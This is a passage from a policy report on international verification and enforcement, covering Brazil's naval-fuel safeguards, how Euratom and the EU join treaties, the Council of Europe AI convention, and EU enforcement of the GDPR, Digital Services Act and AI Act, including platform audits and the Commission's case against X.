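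Much of the work concerned a prototype reactor that Brazil is building on land. In September 2024 Brazil provided updated design information, and the IAEA and ABACC tested a procedure for checking the building against it while protecting sensitive details. These checks are easier during construction, while inspectors can still see parts of the plant that the finished reactor will hide. The IAEA also wrote to France to ask about its help for the programme. France's Additional Protocol gave the IAEA the right to ask, a right it lacked with Brazil, which had no such protocol. France replied that its cooperation on the conventional parts of the submarine had begun in 2008, and that it would go on declaring anything its Protocol required.

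How much of the fuel cycle inspectors can fully check depends on where the special procedures begin. If they start when the navy loads fuel into the submarine, the IAEA and ABACC can follow the uranium through the enrichment plant and the fuel factory and measure it just before they lose sight of it. If they start earlier, a large part of the process will be under lighter checks. Brazil has told the IAEA that every plant making the fuel will be under safeguards. But Stewart (2022), drawing on interviews, reported that Brazil meant to request special procedures for nearly all of its military fuel cycle. He thought this would alarm many countries and expected the negotiations to lead Brazil to consider an Additional Protocol.

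Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls the general exemption for naval fuel a loophole. He has criticised it since the 1980s and fears that large amounts of enriched uranium will end up outside safeguards in Brazil, Australia and South Korea. The IAEA denies that it would lose sight of the fuel altogether and says it aims to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted it. Brazil makes the same case in a working paper published by the United Nations, where it calls its non-proliferation record irreproachable and promises that the submarine will be compatible with its safeguards obligations.

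Neither side can prove its case until the procedures are known. Brazil's plan is less worrying than Australia's in one respect, because Brazil will use low-enriched fuel and Australia will use weapon-grade uranium. But Brazil will make its own fuel, whereas Australia is to receive sealed reactors from abroad and has promised not to enrich uranium. Inspectors therefore have more places to check in Brazil, and the lack of an Additional Protocol matters more there.

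ABACC has taken part in these talks from the beginning. It passes on Brazil's information, attends the meetings and helps to check the prototype. This gives Argentina a view of a neighbour's military project that few countries have. Argentina also has a strong interest in the result, because any procedure that keeps IAEA inspectors away from the fuel would probably keep Argentine ones away too.

The Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2025) told the IAEA's Board in November 2025 that the technical discussions had accelerated and that checks of the prototype's design were regular. Rauf wrote three months later that Brazil's talks had reportedly made more progress than Australia's, though the IAEA's member states still had no clear picture of what the arrangement would contain. Once the arrangement is complete, the IAEA's head will send it to the Board "for appropriate action". Australia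 has its own programme to protect, and its Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna supports this procedure in *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. The mission opposes any parallel process among governments, which it says could put political pressure on the IAEA's technical staff.

No country without nuclear weapons appears to have completed such an arrangement. Australia's consultations were still going on in June 2026 (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 11*, 2026). That September, South Korea formally told the IAEA that it wanted to start its own consultations (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). Unlike Brazil, South Korea already has an Additional Protocol.

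## 1973 to 2026: how regional organisations become parties to treaties

Most treaties are open only to states, so a regional body can join only if the text allows it. Euratom signed the 1973 safeguards agreement with the IAEA alongside its member states, and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement alongside Argentina and Brazil. European lawyers call a treaty a mixed agreement when the organisation and its members are both parties and each takes on the duties it has the power to carry out.

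The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a much larger example. The EU and all 27 of its members are parties. They have a joint target for cutting emissions and divide the work among themselves under EU law.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 admits only states, so the EU cannot join, although its members have. The convention's inspectors come from an organisation in The Hague and deal with each country's national authority, with no European inspectorate in between.

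The Non-Proliferation Treaty also admits only states. But according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, Euratom meets the treaty's requirements through its safeguards agreements without being a party. The member states promised not to build nuclear weapons, and Euratom joined the separate agreement on how to check that promise. A regional body can therefore help verify compliance with a treaty that it cannot sign.

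### The 1978 ruling on Euratom's powers

In 1977 governments began negotiating a convention on the physical protection of nuclear material against theft and sabotage. It would require states to guard shipments, help one another recover stolen material, and prosecute thieves. Belgium asked the European Court of Justice whether Euratom's members could join the convention without Euratom.

The underlying question in the European Court of Justice's *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1978), according to an abstract of the ruling, was whether a power to pass internal laws on a subject brings with it a parallel power to make treaties on it. The Court ruled on 14 November 1978 that Euratom's members could join the convention only if Euratom also joined, to the extent of its own powers. Euratom owns the fissile material in its members' civil plants, so any loss concerns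 it directly. The members had also handed safeguards over to Euratom and could no longer treat them as a matter of national sovereignty.

In a written answer in Hansard (1979), the British energy secretary, Tony Benn, accepted that Euratom had to be associated with its members in the convention, but said its exact role was still undecided. The Court had held that the Europeans need only tell the other parties that powers were divided between Euratom and its members, since the details were an internal matter and might change. This was convenient for the Europeans, but it could leave another government unsure whether to complain to Euratom or to a member state.

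The other governments still had to agree to let Euratom join the convention. According to the European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear* (1979), a special meeting that September failed to agree on terms, but in October the negotiators opened the convention to regional organisations "of an integration or other nature", provided that sovereign states had set them up and that they had the necessary powers. Euratom would have to list its members and the articles that did not apply to it because, for example, it could not put a thief on trial.

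Disputes were another difficulty, because the draft sent them to the International Court of Justice as a last resort and only states can appear there. The final text offers arbitration as an alternative. If the two sides cannot agree on how to arrange it, either can ask the court's president or the UN Secretary-General to appoint arbitrators.

Mixed agreements can be slow to ratify. Under the Euratom Treaty, Euratom and its members had to deposit their ratifications of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material together, so the slowest member held up the rest. The convention opened for signature in March 1980, and they did not deposit their ratifications until September 1991. The EU's main treaties contain no such rule, so the EU was able to join the Paris Agreement in October 2016, when only seven of its then 28 members were ready.

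### What an accession clause has to settle

A government that makes a treaty with a regional organisation needs to know which of its partners can keep each promise. It also needs to know how many votes they have between them, whom to hold responsible for a breach, and what happens if a member leaves the organisation. Four treaties settle these points differently:

| | Paris Agreement | Physical protection convention | Quadripartite Agreement | Council of Europe AI convention |
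|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of powers | The EU declares the extent of its powers | Euratom lists the articles that do not apply to it | The text gives particular jobs to ABACC and the states | The EU joins alone |
| Votes | The EU casts one for each member that is a party, unless any member votes itself | Euratom adds none to its members' votes | All four parties must agree to amendments | Not yet settled |
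| Responsibility | Under a joint target, each member answers for its own emissions level, individually and together with the EU | Euratom answers for matters within its powers | The IAEA's Board can call on ABACC, a state or both to act | The EU answers |
| A member leaves | It remains a party in its own right | It remains a party in its own right | The agreement depends on both states staying in their 1991 bilateral accord | It has to join separately |

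A declaration of competence, which tells a treaty's other parties what an organisation has power over, can be wrong. In 1998 the EU's Council of member governments approved Euratom's entry into the Nuclear Safety Convention. The accompanying declaration recognised Euratom's authority over radiation protection and emergency preparedness, but not over the siting or safe operation of plants. The Commission sued the Council in the European Court of Justice (*Case C-29/99*). According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Court found it artificial to separate protecting public health from the safety of radiation sources, and annulled part of the declaration. The ruling came in 2002, and until then the other parties had been working from an incomplete description of Euratom's powers.

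Responsibility is clearest in the Quadripartite Agreement. In the text published by the Centre for International Law, the IAEA can bring a claim for damage against ABACC or against a state, and the two sides each choose two of the five arbitrators in a dispute. But the agreement lasts only as long as Argentina and Brazil both remain in the bilateral accord that set up their common accounting system. While in force, it suspends some of their older, narrower agreements with the IAEA, which would presumably apply again if either country left the accord. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would still require both countries to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards, so they would need a new agreement, as Britain did when it left Euratom.

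### How an EU law creates a power to make treaties

The EU's founding treaties do not list every subject on which it may negotiate with other countries. The European Court of Justice held in *Opinion 1/76* (1977) that where the EU's institutions have internal powers for a specific objective, they can also make the international commitments needed to reach it.

An older rule allows only the EU, not its member states, to conclude an agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The Court set out this rule in 1971, and it is now in Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) explains that an agreement can have this effect when EU law already covers most of its subject.

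Suppose Germany promised Japan that it would exempt certain AI models from safety tests that EU law requires. Germany would have to break either its promise or EU law, and firms elsewhere in the EU would face different rules. Article 3(2) would prevent Germany from making that promise on its own.

The EU can therefore gain the power to negotiate on a subject by passing a law about it. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, gave the EU this power within three months.

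### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. On 5 September 2024 it opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence (2024) lists the EU among those that may sign. The Commission argued that the convention overlapped so much with the AI Act that the EU should join instead of its member states, and their governments agreed. The European Parliament consented in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May at a meeting in Chișinău (Council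 of Europe, 2026).

No other signatory had ratified the convention by late October. At that point the Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, but only one ratification. The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It therefore cannot enter into force before 1 February 2027.

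The EU's voting rights are also undecided. The conference of the parties must adopt its rules by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its members. If all 20 other signatories joined, that would give it 27 of 47 votes, a majority on its own. A single vote would give it less than 5% of the total. Either result would look unfair to some parties, and the consensus rule lets any party block a decision.

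If the EU does not get the 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside it, even though the EU alone has legal power over the subject. The number of European parties may therefore depend as much on the voting rules as on who holds the legal powers.

As a model for verification, the convention offers very little. Each party reports on its own measures and appoints its own oversight body, and there are no international inspectors. It does show that other governments will accept the EU as a treaty partner on AI, and that the EU can get through its own procedures in under two years. Both were easier because the convention leaves out the most sensitive activities:

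- National defence is outside its scope altogether.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption would be a serious gap in an agreement meant to control dangerous models, because a developer could train such a model and keep it inside the company. A verification agreement would have to cover training itself.

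### The national-security limit

The AI Act gives the EU powers over a civilian market. It does not apply to AI systems that firms sell or governments use exclusively for military or national security purposes. The limit on national security also comes from the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State" (Article 4(2)).

When the governments approved the convention, they told the Commission, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), not to discuss or take any position on national-security uses of AI at the conference of the parties. The Commission therefore cannot use those meetings to offer inspections of military data centres.

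Suppose a future treaty required its parties to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. A French company trains a commercial model above that threshold, and the French defence ministry trains another on its own chips. The EU could probably accept the duty to declare the company's run, because the AI Act already regulates such models, but only France could promise to declare the ministry's run.

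If the EU joined this treaty alone, the military run would go undeclared, and the United States or China would be unlikely to accept that while declaring their own. If France joined alone, it would be making promises about commercial models that the EU already regulates. A treaty covering both runs would therefore almost certainly have to be a mixed agreement.

The EU can sign international agreements under its foreign and security policy if the member governments agree unanimously. This could give it a seat in the negotiations and a role in coordinating its members' positions, but it would not give the Commission authority to inspect their armed forces.

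Euratom has had a similar limit since 1958, because its safeguards exclude material in military use. In 2006 the Court again held that the Euratom Treaty does not cover military uses, in a case about a British nuclear submarine under repair in Gibraltar. Euratom has still worked with the IAEA, which suggests that a regional body can be useful without authority over defence.

The nuclear exemption is much narrower in practice, though. Mildenstein writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin that all nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons remains under Euratom safeguards. So since Britain left, the exemption matters mainly for France. The other members gave up nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No comparable treaty bars them from military AI, so all 27 members could use the AI exemption.

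Nuclear material is also easier to track between civil and military use than AI models or chips. When France moves plutonium from a civil plant to a weapons programme, the civil stock falls by a measurable amount, but a defence ministry could copy a commercial model without changing any civil records. A data centre could train a commercial model in March and a military one in April on the same chips. The AI Act's exemption covers only systems used exclusively for national security, so the commercial model would stay under the Act, but somebody would have to establish what the chips were used for each month.

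The Additional Protocol splits declarations between Euratom and national governments, and an AI agreement could do the same. The EU could be responsible for commercial models, while each government dealt directly with the global inspectorate about its military and intelligence systems. The inspectorate would have to compare the two sets of declarations, because a training run left out of both would appear never to have happened.

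An agreement on chip inventories would need more legal work. The AI Act regulates models and systems but does not require data centre owners to declare their chips. The agreement would therefore overlap less with existing EU law, and the case for leaving it to the EU alone would be weaker. The EU could strengthen that case by passing a law on chip reporting first.

The Council has said that it will assess the division of powers separately for each future agreement on AI. New legislation could extend the EU's authority over commercial chips and models, but giving it authority over national security would require an amendment to its founding treaties that every member state would have to ratify.

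## 2018 to 2026: central or national enforcement of European technology law

An outside inspectorate that signs an agreement with the EU needs to know which European office will do the checking. The EU can let national authorities enforce its laws or give that job to the Commission. In three technology laws since 2018, the Commission has taken on a larger share of enforcement, mostly from the countries where the largest firms have their European headquarters.

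### Data protection and the lead authority

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, limits what organisations may do with personal data. National data protection authorities enforce it. A company such as Meta has users in every member state, so the authorities of all 27 could in principle investigate it over the same conduct. The GDPR avoids this by putting one authority in charge, the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment. Lawyers call this a one-stop shop.

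If an Austrian complains about an app run from Dublin, the case goes through these steps:

1. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority.
2. The Irish authority investigates and writes a draft decision, including any fine.
3. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object, with reasons.
4. If the Irish authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and the others get two more weeks. If it does not, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit.
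5. The board settles the dispute by a two-thirds vote, or later by a simple majority if it cannot reach two-thirds. The Irish authority then has a month to issue a final decision that follows the board's.

The board can therefore overrule a lead authority. In 2023 the Irish authority drafted a decision against Meta over transfers of user data to the United States and proposed no fine. Other authorities objected, the board sided with them, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion. But the board needs a draft or a formal dispute to act on, so it can correct a weak decision more easily than it can speed up a late one. An authority that cannot wait may order temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months.

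### Why the big cases went to Ireland

Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all run their European business from Ireland, which attracted many such companies with low corporate tax. The Irish authority therefore leads many of the largest cases for the whole EU, although the country has only about five million people. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* says that Ireland and France issued nearly 90% of Europe's fines by value in 2025, and links this to the technology headquarters there.

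Ireland has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. Almost 30% of that is the Meta fine that the Irish draft had left out. In 2025, one decision against TikTok over transfers of user data to China accounted for €530 million of the year's €530.8 million. Such totals depend on one or two cases, so they are a poor guide to how well a regulator works.

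Large cases can be very slow. Meta reported a set of data breaches in September 2018, and the Irish authority issued its final decisions, with fines of €251 million, more than six years later, in December 2024 (*Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report*, 2025). One case does not give an average, but six years is long enough for the product under investigation to have changed completely.

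The Data Protection Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority in 2025, 43% more than in 2024. However, it received 315 and rejected or dismissed only 34, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, so its backlog probably grew.

The EDPB counted 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and 572 final decisions in 2025. The previous year had 982 procedures, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, and the board did not have to issue a binding decision in either year. The board considers this a sign of growing consensus. That may be right, but disputes would also fall if lead authorities circulated fewer contentious drafts, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

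Differences between national procedures caused part of the delay. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) introduces common procedures. The authority that receives a complaint must pass it to the presumed lead authority within six weeks, and the board settles disagreements about who leads (Arthur Cox, *Cross-border processing complaints*). Investigations must finish within 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases, or within 12 months for cases that need only simple cooperation (Eubelius, *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*). If these limits had applied to an investigation opened when Meta reported its breaches, the Irish authority would have had to finish it by December 2020 at the latest.

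The new procedures cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. They keep the lead-authority rule, so the same authority will handle most of the same companies, but it will have to meet a deadline.

### The Commission takes over the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online platforms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, have extra duties to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, and must pay for outside audits.

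The Commission alone enforces these extra duties. It can also enforce the Act's ordinary rules against the largest platforms. The country where a platform has its main establishment may enforce those ordinary rules only if the Commission has not opened a case on the same infringement. National authorities called Digital Services Coordinators remain responsible for enforcing the Act against all other providers.

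The Commission's first draft, in December 2020, would have let the host country act first. Member governments changed this in 2021, partly because GDPR cases had piled up in Dublin and partly because the platforms were so large. Legislators cited the platforms' reach and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms" when they gave the Commission further powers over them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

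In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into X over Grok, the chatbot on its platform, after manipulated sexual images appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). Because X's European company is in Dublin, the Irish coordinator would have led this case under a GDPR-style rule, just as the Irish data protection authority still leads cases about how X uses personal data.

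### Which AI systems the AI Office supervises

The AI Act divides supervision mainly by type of product. The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose AI models. National "market surveillance authorities" supervise most AI systems, which are products built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The idea of using such authorities comes from product safety law, where they check toys and machines.

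Chatbots from the big developers do not fit this division well, because one firm makes both the model and the product. The original Act had already given the AI Office powers over such systems. The 2026 regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, made its authority exclusive and extended it to systems from sister companies of the model's developer and to AI on the largest platforms. The current division, set out in the European Commission's *Article 75* and the regulation's preamble, looks like this:

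| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI model | AI Office |
| System built by the model's own provider or a company in the same group | AI Office, with the exceptions below |
| System that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| System built on another firm's model | National authority, unless it is part of a very large platform or search engine |
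| System used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Four kinds of system stay with national authorities even when one company makes both the model and the system:

- AI connected with products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices
- AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions
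- AI for the administration of justice

An AI tool's developer and its user can have different supervisors. If a Spanish employer uses an American developer's hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the developer and a Spanish authority supervises the employer.

The national authorities must also help the AI Office with inspections on their territory and accompany it when it needs a public authority's data. If they suspect an infringement by a firm under the Office's supervision, they can ask the Office to act, and it has four months to say whether it will and why. If they cannot finish a case because they cannot get information about the underlying model, the Office must send them what it considers relevant within 30 days.

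Enforcement is divided even within the Commission. It has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, so its Digital Services Act team and the AI Office both supervise OpenAI. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, information obtained under either the Digital Services Act or the AI Act can be used to enforce the other law only if the company agrees. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments.

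### How many national authorities exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint a market surveillance authority and a "notifying authority", which approves the bodies that test products. By 17 June 2026 only nine had appointed both, according to a table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. Twelve had appointed one or published plans, and six had appointed neither. Germany's law took effect on 29 July and gave the federal network regulator the central role (Techkoll, *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll*, 2026), bringing the number of states with both authorities to at least ten.

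Appointing an authority in law does not ensure that it functions. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025. But a year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet assigned national supervision and that people had nowhere to complain. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the Act.

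Other counts are higher because they measure something else. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 countries by September, including bodies in Austria and Belgium, where the institute had found no appointments in June. The law firm CMS counts far more in its article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Two-thirds of the countries in Cabas Arráiz's database divide the work among several existing regulators, such as those for telecoms, finance and data protection.

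The delay matters less because the omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. But the bans on certain practices and the new transparency rules are already enforceable, and in many countries it is unclear who would enforce them.

### Speed, expertise and local knowledge

The late national appointments are the best evidence that central enforcement is at least faster to set up. When enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office had staff, while most member states were a year behind schedule with their appointments.

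The evidence on the speed of individual cases is thinner. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case. The Meta breach case took six years, but it involved different law and different facts. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's own party, said in autumn 2026 that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so fast.

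The argument from expertise is stronger for models than for systems. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. If those 72 people were divided equally among 27 national authorities, each would have fewer than three. The firms these staff supervise employ thousands of engineers. People who can test a frontier model are scarce and expensive, so it would make little sense for 27 countries to compete for them in order to examine the same model.

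Local knowledge matters more for regulating how a model is used than for regulating the model itself. Whether a program treats job applicants fairly in Portugal depends on Portuguese employment law and on what Portuguese employers do with its rankings. A regulator that already knows a country's hospitals or banks has an advantage in supervising the AI they use, and the exceptions in Article 75 reflect this. Local knowledge adds little to the supervision of a general-purpose model, because the weights are the same in every country. It would still be useful for a visit to a data centre, where inspectors need help with access and perhaps with the language.

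### Capture and political pressure

A host state has an incentive to go easy on companies that pay it taxes and employ its citizens, although the evidence that this incentive decided Irish cases is weak. The Irish authority's long delays and its Meta draft, which proposed no fine, are consistent with leniency. But an authority intent on protecting these companies would be unlikely to have fined them €4 billion, even allowing for the board's corrections. Understaffing and procedures that differed between countries would explain the delays equally well.

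Central enforcement removes the host state's incentive to be lenient but could replace it with a European one. The AI Office promotes AI as well as policing it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists "innovation and adoption" among the subjects its new chief scientific adviser will work on. An office that wants European developers to succeed may hesitate to take a successful developer's model off the market.

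The main worry about a single enforcer is outside pressure. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares). The Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so in a dispute about AI, a foreign government can put pressure on the people deciding the fine by threatening European exports.

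Under the lead-authority rule, national enforcement would put that pressure mainly on Ireland rather than spread it over 27 governments. Ireland depends heavily on American investment and would find the pressure harder to resist than the Commission does. The GDPR's main advantage here is that the other national authorities can object to a weak decision proposed by the Irish authority and outvote it. Article 75 entitles a national authority to a statement of reasons if it asks the AI Office to act and the Office decides not to, but it gives national authorities no vote to reverse that decision. A central enforcer with a check like the GDPR's would combine the Commission's greater ability to resist pressure with a way to overrule weak decisions.

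### What one counterpart would offer a global inspectorate

If national authorities enforced the rules, a global AI inspectorate following ten large developers that sell throughout the EU could face 270 combinations of developer and authority. With the AI Office, it would have ten files in one place. It could negotiate one reporting format and one set of inspection procedures, as the IAEA did with Euratom, without waiting for every member state to appoint an authority.

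A single office offers a smaller gain over a lead-authority system, which would also keep one file per developer, though in several countries. Under the GDPR, it took seven years and a new regulation just to make the lead authorities' procedures compatible. A single office can apply the same test to a French model and an American one and compare the results, which would be more useful to an inspectorate than the reduction in correspondence.

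The AI Office could not be the only European counterpart, however, because military systems and chip inventories lie outside its powers.

Relying on one office also creates a single point of failure. If the Commission stalled a case for the sake of a trade deal, a global inspectorate could lose its source of information on every commercial model the AI Office supervised. It could not count on national authorities instead, because Article 75 obliges them to help only the AI Office. The inspectorate would therefore want some direct access to developers, as the IAEA has to plants that Euratom inspects.

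## 2022 to 2026: audits and technical inspection of online platforms

The better a European office can find things out for itself, the more work a global inspectorate could leave to it. The European Commission's longest experience of checking complicated software comes from enforcing the Digital Services Act. It enforces the Act against the largest platforms itself, partly because data protection cases had piled up in Ireland. Commission officials have wide powers to look inside a platform, but most checks still begin with what the platform reports.

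### From self-assessment to inspection

These are the main checks in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022):

| Check | Article | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 34 | The platform assesses the risks its service creates, once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| Risk reduction | 35 | The platform takes reasonable and effective measures against those risks |
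| Audit | 37 | An outside firm hired by the platform gives an opinion each year on whether it has met its duties |
| Data access | 40 | Vetted researchers can obtain internal data to study the risks, and a wider group of researchers can use public data |
| Questions and interviews | 67, 68 | The Commission can demand information and interview people who agree to it |
| Inspection | 69 | Commission officials can enter premises, copy records and require explanations of algorithms |
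| Monitoring | 72 | The Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts |
| Decision and fine | 73, 74 | The Commission can find a breach and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover |

The risks are very broad and include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health and children (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). None of these has a standard unit of measurement, so each platform has a lot of freedom to decide what to measure and what counts as a serious risk.

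A researcher applies for a platform's internal data through the national regulators. The regulator in the platform's home country decides whether the researcher and the project qualify and, if they do, sends the platform a request. The Commission can ask the platform directly and can fine it up to 1% of turnover for a misleading answer.

The audit is the only outside check that every very large platform gets each year. Euratom inspects nuclear plants regularly, but the Act does not require the Commission to do the same with platforms.

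### What the auditors found

Under Article 37, an auditor cannot have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the year before the audit, and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the platform still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, though it can reject them if it gives reasons.

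Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 reports available a year later. (KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.) The overall opinion was negative for 19 of the 23. One platform got a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

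The opinions on individual duties look much better. Excluding duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, 79% were positive in 2025, up from 72%, and only 6% were negative. A few failures are evidently enough to make the overall opinion negative. How auditors report also affects the figures. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions in 2024 to the highest share of negative opinions of any platform, but its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, which KPMG then applied to every duty in that article.

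For the risk duties, KPMG's figures for 2025 are:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider the factors behind them, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | None |
| Reduce the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

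Auditors were most confident when judging whether a platform had kept its paperwork. They reached no conclusion in more than a sixth of cases when judging whether it had assessed and reduced its risks.

Most of these gaps come from an audit industry policy. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, explains that an industry group advised auditors to withhold an opinion, in many cases, when the Commission is already investigating the same duty. The group's members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, the policy left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without an opinion on their risk duties. An investigation suggests that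 something may be wrong, so auditors tend to withhold their opinion where an independent one would be most useful.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored this advice. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the risk duties. One of the gaps it found was that X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but never produced the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO, a member of the industry group, gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

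X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. Even so, other auditors can see that the one firm that failed a platform on these duties lost the client. In the second round, according to KPMG, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty. Its overall opinion was negative only because so many investigations were open.

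### How auditors test an algorithm

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors applied the same rules to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors worked to a general standard whose techniques come from financial auditing: reading documents, questioning managers, and watching a procedure or repeating it themselves.

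This works reasonably well for a company's accounts, because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. It is less suited to a recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees next, because its behaviour depends on the user. Solarova and colleagues cite a test in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for recommending 34% of the videos seen by accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok gives reasons would not have found that these were false.

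Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined audit reports from 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares eight platforms' audits on the duty to let influencers label paid content. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

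These studies rely on published reports, which leave out confidential material, so some auditors may have done more than they disclosed. But a global inspectorate that received only the auditor's opinion would also be unable to tell whether the auditor had run a thorough test or interviewed a manager.

### The X case from first request to fine

The Commission does not have to accept an audit, and its case against X shows what it can establish for itself. The stricter duties applied to X from 28 August 2023. Its first risk assessment was due that day but arrived on 14 September, after the Commission had written to ask about risks to elections and public debate. The main steps after that, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025), were:

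- 12 October 2023: the Commission sends its first formal request for information
- 18 December 2023: it opens proceedings
- 12 July 2024: it sends X its preliminary findings
- 5 December 2025: it finds three breaches and fines X €120 million

The Commission took nine months to reach its preliminary findings and almost 17 more to issue a decision. It did not publish the decision, but the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) uses the text to work out where the evidence came from.

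The first breach concerned X's blue checkmark. It had once meant that Twitter had confirmed who owned an account, but X began selling it to subscribers. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application, too little time to confirm anyone's identity.

The second was about advertising. Article 39 requires a searchable public archive of the advertisements a platform has shown. Commission staff tried X's archive and found that every report, even an empty one, took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive because the page always checked for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. French researchers had collected advertisements that users in France saw in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58% of them in the archive. The Commission's own research later supported this finding.

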